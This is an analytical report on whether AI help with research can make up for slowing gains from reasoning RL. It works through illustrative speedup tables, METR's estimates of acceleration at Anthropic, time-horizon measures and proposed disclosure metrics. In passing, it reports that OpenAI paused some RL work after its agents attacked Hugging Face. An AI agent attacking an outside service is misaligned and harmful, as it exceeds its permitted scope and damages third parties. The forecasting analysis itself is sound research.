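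The revenue loop adds to the risk from flattening. If models improve more slowly, customers may spend less than AI companies planned, and investors may put in less money. The companies would then buy fewer chips, which would slow both training and research. Existing contracts for chips and data centers would delay this effect, so compute could keep growing for a year or two after the gains from reasoning RL flatten.

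### How long each round takes

The Jones equation assumes that every improvement helps the next piece of research immediately, but researchers may have to wait for a new training run before they can use a more capable model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete one round of this feedback loop. He shows that, however large the gain from each round, progress can approach infinite speed at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

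Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI supplied all the labor for making faster computers, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then half a year, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. But suppose, for illustration, that no doubling can take less than six months. Computers would then be only 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed would keep doubling every six months.

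With partial automation, the delay mainly affects how soon a company benefits from feedback. In the twofold case, feedback raises the pace to 1.28 times its old level after one round, 1.36 after two and 1.38 after three. If each round takes nine months, the second ends after a year and a half. This simple version assumes algorithms respond fully within each round, but with a low λ they would take longer.

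Some rounds can take only seconds or minutes, such as when an agent improves its own prompts and tools, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Pretraining a better model takes months, and designing a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can shorten the wait for a new model by repeatedly improving an existing one after pretraining, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

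Reasoning RL has made this shortcut especially valuable because companies could release several much better models without pretraining a new one each time. If RL gains flatten and most improvements have to come from new pretrained models, the generation time could lengthen. If it rose from four months to nine, for example, two rounds of feedback would take 18 months instead of eight. The speedup would then compound more slowly, even if each new model helped researchers as much as the last.

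## Putting the estimates together and checking them against measured progress

Whether AI can make up for the lost pace depends on how much of the research it speeds up, and by how much. The three cases below range from modest help to nearly complete automation. All three use the earlier accounting in which RL is half of algorithmic progress. When RL stops contributing, ECI growth slows from 15 points a year to 12. The other work on algorithms contributes 3 points a year, so it has to go twice as fast to restore the original pace, which makes the break-even speedup 2.

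Amdahl's law gives the labor speedup in each case. The research speedup comes from the production function for labor and experiment compute, with the two weighted equally and the number of chips fixed. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Share of the old week that AI speeds up | Task speedup | Labor speedup | ρ | Research speedup | ECI points a year | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
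| Low | 50% | 2 | 1.33 | −0.4 | 1.15 | 12.5 | 15% |
| Middle | 80% | 4 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 50% |
| High | 95% | 10 | 6.9 | 0 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 160% |

Only the high case restores the old pace, and its speedup is larger than the modest one this scenario assumes. It also needs both of its favorable inputs. If AI made 80% of the old week's work ten times as fast, or 95% of it four times as fast, the research speedup would be about 1.9 even with ρ at 0. The last two columns show the pace soon after the speedup arrives. If the speedup then stopped rising, part of the gain would fade as ideas got harder to find.

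Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows which ones matter most (illustrative arithmetic):

| Input | Range | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of labor | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.27 to 1.83 |
| Share of the old week that AI speeds up | 50% to 95% | 1.25 to 1.73 |
| Task speedup | 2 to 10 | 1.27 to 1.74 |
| ρ | −0.4 to 0 | 1.52 to 1.58 |

The weight of labor affects the answer most and is one of the least certain inputs, although all three cases fix it at one half. OpenAI's survey implies a weight of about 0.4, which would lower the middle case from 1.5 to 1.4, but that survey asked staff about a hypothetical trade.

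### Counting today's speedup twice

The three cases compare a company that has AI's help with one that has none. A forecaster in late 2026 usually starts instead from the measured pace of progress, which already includes the speedup from AI's help, so only a further rise in that speedup can offset a later slowdown.

If the research speedup is already 1.25, the working figure for late 2026, the 3 points a year from work outside RL include AI's contribution. Without AI, the same staff and chips would have produced 2.4 points. If RL stops contributing and the speedup stays at 1.25, the pace drops to 12 points a year, and AI makes up none of the loss because its contribution is already counted. To make up the loss, work outside RL would have to produce 6 points a year instead of 3, which requires a speedup of 2.5 over research without AI.

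Measured this way, the middle case restores a fifth of the loss instead of half, because going from 1.25 to 1.5 raises the 3 points to 3.6. The high case still restores slightly more than all of the loss. The low case falls below today's working figure, so it restores none of it.

A research speedup of 2.5 would require a labor speedup far above today's working figure of 1.7. With equal weights and fixed compute, the labor speedup would have to be 6.3 if ρ is 0 and 10.8 if ρ is −0.4. In the second case, even an AI that made every research task ten times as fast would fall just short (illustrative arithmetic).

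A higher estimate of today's speedup therefore raises the target. If the speedup is already 1.6, it has to reach 3.2 to offset the same loss. The higher estimate is still partly good news, because it would mean the speedup has risen quickly.

### Published models that run the whole chain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a model in December 2025 of how AI's coding ability affects the pace of progress. In the model, AI gradually takes over coding, and coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company completes. The model then multiplies that number by research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.

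The three cases above have no separate term for taste, and adding one could change the estimates a lot. Better taste raises the value of every experiment, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit the gains from taste the way it limits the gains from extra labor. As an illustration, if AI made the average experiment 20% more valuable, the middle case would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. But the agents in the shadow evaluations showed poor judgment when they worked alone, which suggests that people still supply most of the taste.

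When the model was released, its estimate of AI's boost to algorithmic research was only 1.1x under one author's median settings. That author also assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which implies earlier automation.

This change is hard to apply to a scenario where gains from RL flatten, because the recent doubling time comes from years of rapid RL scaling. One of the model's authors treats a possible temporary boost as part of the uncertainty about the current doubling time. A forecaster who assumes that the boost ends should lengthen the doubling time, not just widen the range around it.

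In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from a later point. They assume that AI can already do all of the research on algorithms and that hardware doesn't increase. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These estimates depend on how much research speeds up when AI takes over, the returns to research effort, and how far algorithms can improve before reaching a limit.

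These probabilities assume an AI that can replace the whole research staff, so they do not apply to partial automation. They do show how much the remaining manual work matters. In the middle case above, people still do a fifth of the original week's work without help, and overall progress after gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flatten speeds up by only about an eighth.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked for an unconditional forecast. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. Suppose, for illustration, that this speedup required full automation and followed it 60% of the time, as Davidson and Houlden estimate. The experts' forecast would then imply about a one-in-three chance of full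 automation early enough to produce the speedup by 2029, and the superforecasters' forecast would imply about one in eight.

The forecasts predate the 2026 evidence, in particular METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They are a useful record of what informed people expected beforehand, but a forecaster should not use them as current odds.

### Capability indexes at OpenAI and Anthropic

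The chain of estimates can also be tested against measured progress. As an illustration, if algorithms, including RL, supplied 6 of every 15 points, a research speedup of 1.25 should have raised the overall pace by about 10%. A change that small would be hard to see in the ECI, where one strong or delayed model can shift the slope.

The biggest change in the ECI came around April 2024, when its pace nearly doubled. AI could not have caused this, because coding agents became useful to researchers only later. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

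If AI's help caused the whole difference between 14 and 16.4, algorithms would be advancing about 1.4 times as fast as before (illustrative arithmetic). That is within the chain's range of 1.1 to 1.6 for late 2026. But this compares a company's own index with a public one, over different periods and possibly different models, so part or all of the gap could come from differences in measurement.

Anthropic's figures are much harder to reconcile with the chain. METR's 11-week review used Anthropic's version of the index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

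If AI's help accounts for 80% of the increase, that help alone would raise the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old one. If algorithms supplied 40% of earlier progress, they would now have to advance 2.8 times as fast to produce that pace. That exceeds even the high case, in which AI makes 95% of the old week's work ten times as fast. If extra research effort partly duplicates existing work, the research speedup would have to be larger still.

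Either the chain misses much of what AI contributes, or the index overstates the acceleration AI has caused. The chain's estimate could be too low if agents save a lot of experiment compute or improve researchers' choices, since both would raise research output without showing up as faster labor. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration if automating further research tasks is speeding up progress even more.

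There are also good reasons to discount the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with other companies. He also cites work by Imas and Garicano finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

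The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Todd had warned in the spring that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. The internal models make a one-off jump less likely, but outsiders can't check their scores.

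METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, algorithms advance 1.6 times as fast, which is the top of the chain's range. Both kinds of evidence therefore allow a research speedup of about 1.6, which makes it a reasonable working figure for Anthropic. The 1.6 figure is a compromise between conflicting estimates, and METR's central figure would support a much higher number. For companies without similar evidence, 1.25 is still reasonable.

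### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy provides a stricter test, because it requires two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate to happen in one year. An unusually good model could double the index's growth for a few months, but the faster pace would have to last a full year to pass the test.

Estimates have risen toward that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's review, estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer internal models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the review and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

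Her conclusion is plausible but depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, when the frontier ECI was already rising almost twice as fast as before. For a company that had kept up with the frontier, twice that pace would be far faster than twice the 2018–2024 pace. If Anthropic's own progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, passing the test would mean less. Her conclusion also depends on whether the test counts all progress or only the part AI caused, which METR's central estimates put at about 1.7.

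Anthropic's earlier public statements are a weak guide here. In May 2026, METR criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR later reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

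### Time horizons on benchmarks and real work

METR's time horizon should be well suited to detecting a slowdown, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models of early 2026 had already reached that level at a 50% success rate. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the measured horizons, which keeps the measure usable for longer. Naam, for example, gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80%.

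*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on METR's older trend. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Assessing this scenario requires testing that forecast, but the measure is becoming unreliable in the same years. If no slowdown appeared, it would be hard to tell whether growth had stayed fast or the measure had failed to detect the slowdown.

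Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of agents' work inside AI companies. In METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points, so he can predict a model's horizon from its ECI score. He finds that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His predictions are about 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

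He raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Without that correction, the gap would be wider. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on the speed of different people. METR bases task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own specialists would take, correcting for a tenfold difference leaves a three- to fourfold gap. As an illustration, at five ECI points per doubling and 14 points a year, that gap equals seven to nine months of progress. But tenfold is an upper estimate, and Naam does not think this difference in speed explains the discrepancy.

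His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, since the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. That result depends heavily on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's published rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks are enough to draw a rough success curve for March and another for October:

| OpenAI's agents (illustrative) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
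|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation places each group of tasks at the middle of its range and assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. The 80% figures are less reliable because they require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could affect both rows.

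Agents can improve a lot at long tasks while still failing one short task in five, since vague instructions or broken tools can cause a failure on a task of any length. For partial automation, the 50% row matters more when a researcher can quickly check and redo the work, and the 80% row matters more when errors have serious consequences or are hard to find. Naam's evidence therefore counts strongly against forecasts of agents working unsupervised for days, but less strongly against a modest research speedup.

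Naam credits METR with understanding the difference between benchmarks and real work, and with trying to improve its benchmarks. He is more critical of Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic reports the largest acceleration, so its success rates on real tasks would be especially useful.

### Why steady progress is ambiguous

Suppose the ECI keeps rising 15 points a year through 2028. RL might still be contributing 3 of those points, other algorithms 3, and compute 9. But RL's contribution might also have fallen to 1 point while AI's help raised other algorithms' contribution from 3 to 5. Both cases add up to 15, so someone who saw only the total might conclude that gains from RL had not flattened, or that AI had made no difference.

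The model by Whitfill and colleagues instead explains a steady trend as the result of steady growth in chips alone. If that is right, AI's help to researchers and the recent scaling of RL may have contributed little to the trend. A slowdown in compute growth would test this explanation.

To tell continued RL gains from automation that is offsetting their decline, a forecaster needs measurements from inside the research process:

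| Observation | If RL gains continue | If AI's help offsets their decline |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute per model | May still grow faster than total training compute | Grows no faster than the total, or each increase adds less |
| Gain from the same RL increase on the same base model | About as large as before | Smaller than before |
| Gain at fixed training compute, with the RL stage unchanged | Grows at the old rate | Grows faster |
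| Research output per unit of experiment compute | No clear rise | Rises |
| Progress when researchers lose their agents but keep their chips | Slows slightly | Slows sharply |

RL compute per model is the easiest of these to disclose. A company could publish it as a share of total training compute without revealing either amount. The share alone cannot show whether gains from RL have flattened, because better recipes could keep improving RL after its compute stops growing faster than the total. Applying the same increase in RL to one base model tests this directly.

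Measuring gains at fixed compute separates the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets. Every quarter, a company could train a model on the same compute budget, using its latest methods but leaving the RL stage unchanged. If, hypothetically, efficiency outside RL used to double each year and now rises 2.8-fold, that part of research is advancing about 1.5 times as fast (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). The company would have to subtract the effect of extra staff and experiment chips before crediting AI with any remaining speedup.

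Measuring research output per unit of experiment compute helps with that subtraction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says that OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. But that number can rise while experiments per unit of compute fall. If each researcher ran twice as many experiments on three times as much compute, each unit of compute would support a third fewer experiments.

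A company can also run more experiments without discovering more useful methods. A better measure would be the total efficiency gain from every method the company adopts, divided by the experiment compute used to find those methods. Even a constant ratio could be a sign of AI's help, because the ratio should normally fall as ideas get harder to find.

Interruptions could provide evidence about what causes progress. OpenAI paused some RL work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a short pause in RL provides little evidence of what agents contribute. A company would learn more by withdrawing its best agents from some research teams for several months without changing how many chips those teams have.

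Agents can help build RL environments, so RL might keep delivering gains only because AI supplies it with new tasks. In that case, both explanations would be partly right. To detect this, a company could train two copies of the same base model with equal RL compute, one on last year's environments and one on the current ones. If only the current environments still produce large gains, the company would then need to estimate how many of them it could have built without agents.

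Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing internally and how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI. Both figures would help with all of these comparisons. OpenAI now sorts its evidence into the inputs to research, the research process and the resulting gains in capability. This would let readers compare output with input if OpenAI also published the missing compute figures.

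Anthropic already has much of the necessary data. Mowshowitz lists what METR could examine, including past efficiency in pretraining and RL, training compute by type of work, and records of which staff contributed to progress. Anthropic redacted material partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. But it could publish separate growth rates for pretraining and RL efficiency, each relative to its 2024 level, without describing the methods behind them.
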